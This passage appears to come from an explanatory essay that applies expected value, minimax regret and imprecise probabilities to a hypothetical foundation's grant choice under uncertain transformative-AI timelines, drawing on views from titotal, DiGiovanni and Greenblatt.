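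Forecasters can disagree enough to change the decision. In June 2025 Lifland's revised model gave a chance of about 25–40% that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027. Peter Wildeford, who had made his own forecast from METR's data, gave 2027 less than 10%. Neither forecast was about transformative AI in 2028, but if the foundation had used them as values of *p*, Wildeford's forecast and the low end of Lifland's range would have favoured scholarships, and the high end of Lifland's range would have favoured some of each.

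### When the compromise is a poor plan

A blogger who works on AI governance admired titotal's technical criticism but doubted that the field has good plans that work across different timelines. If transformative AI is a few years away, someone might do best to go straight into state-level policy or work with the current administration, but if it's thirty years away, they might do better to build expertise in industry or a federal institution. Someone who tries to prepare for both may end up doing a poor job of each.

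Suppose the compromise, some of each, scores only 45 for 2028 and 50 for 2045. One of the other grants now has a higher expected score whatever *p* is: scholarships if *p* is below 44%, and hiring experts if it's above. But the compromise's largest shortfall, 55, is still the smallest of the three, so it is still the minimax-regret choice. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding the worst mistake might accept that, but someone who wants the best expected result should choose one of the other two, and needs a probability to know which.

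The same blogger thought titotal worried too much about people who overreact to early dates, when far more people do nothing at all. The blogger was right that doing nothing is also a bet, but too casual in seeing saving less for a few years or putting off having children as a fair hedge. People can usually rebuild their savings, but some who delay having children won't be able to have them later. titotal's warning about actions that could go badly wrong applies to decisions like delaying children, even if a 2028 date is fairly likely.

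### One probability or a range

Two other commenters on titotal's critique disagreed about what form a rough probability should take. Anthony DiGiovanni thought many of the faults titotal had found came from using precise distributions for things nobody knows precisely. He would use imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probabilities instead of one.

A single probability, such as a 35% chance that transformative AI arrives in 2028, already expresses uncertainty. DiGiovanni worries that a forecaster may have no reason to say 35% rather than 30%. When DiGiovanni can't find a reason to prefer one number to another, he keeps both. But he thinks the pace of AI progress is reason to reject 2060 as a median date for artificial general intelligence.

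On DiGiovanni's view, the foundation has reason to prefer one grant to another only if it does at least as well at every probability in the set and better at one or more. Suppose the set runs from 20% to 50%, with the scores in the table. Funding some of each scores higher than hiring experts at every probability in that range, so the foundation can rule out spending everything on experts. But scholarships score higher than some of each at 20% (80 to 69) and lower at 50% (50 to 67.5). DiGiovanni would say that expected value permits either, so the foundation has to choose between them on other grounds.

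Ryan Greenblatt thinks an ideal reasoner would have precise probabilities and choose whatever has the highest expected value. In practice, he thinks people should usually act on their best estimates, with extra caution where an action could do serious harm. He expects them to get worse results on average if they use ranges of probabilities instead.

Under Greenblatt's approach, a best estimate of 35% gives some of each a higher score than scholarships, 68.25 to 65. At 30%, scholarships score higher, 70 to 68.5. Where the money goes therefore depends on a difference of five percentage points that nobody can justify. The choice hardly matters if 30% and 35% are both about right, because the scores are so close. But if 20% and 50% are equally reasonable, the foundation could lose 11 points by choosing some of each when 20% is right, or 17.5 by choosing scholarships when 50% is right.

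Greenblatt also argued that an honest range for a question like this would run nearly from 0 to 1. He thought people would then never find an action that was good across the whole range, and would fall back on doing nothing. DiGiovanni replied that his view treats doing nothing as just one more option to compare with the others. He also denied that ranges have to be so wide, especially for decisions about one's own life. But if the foundation's range did run from 5% to 95%, DiGiovanni's rule would permit all three grants and wouldn't help it choose.

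DiGiovanni admits that he can't say exactly how precise a probability should be, and the ends of a range can be as hard to justify as a single number. If the foundation's range started at 32% instead of 20%, funding some of each would beat funding only scholarships at every probability in the range, so his rule would reject funding only scholarships. The foundation would find it as hard to justify starting at 32% as Greenblatt would to justify saying 35% instead of 30%.
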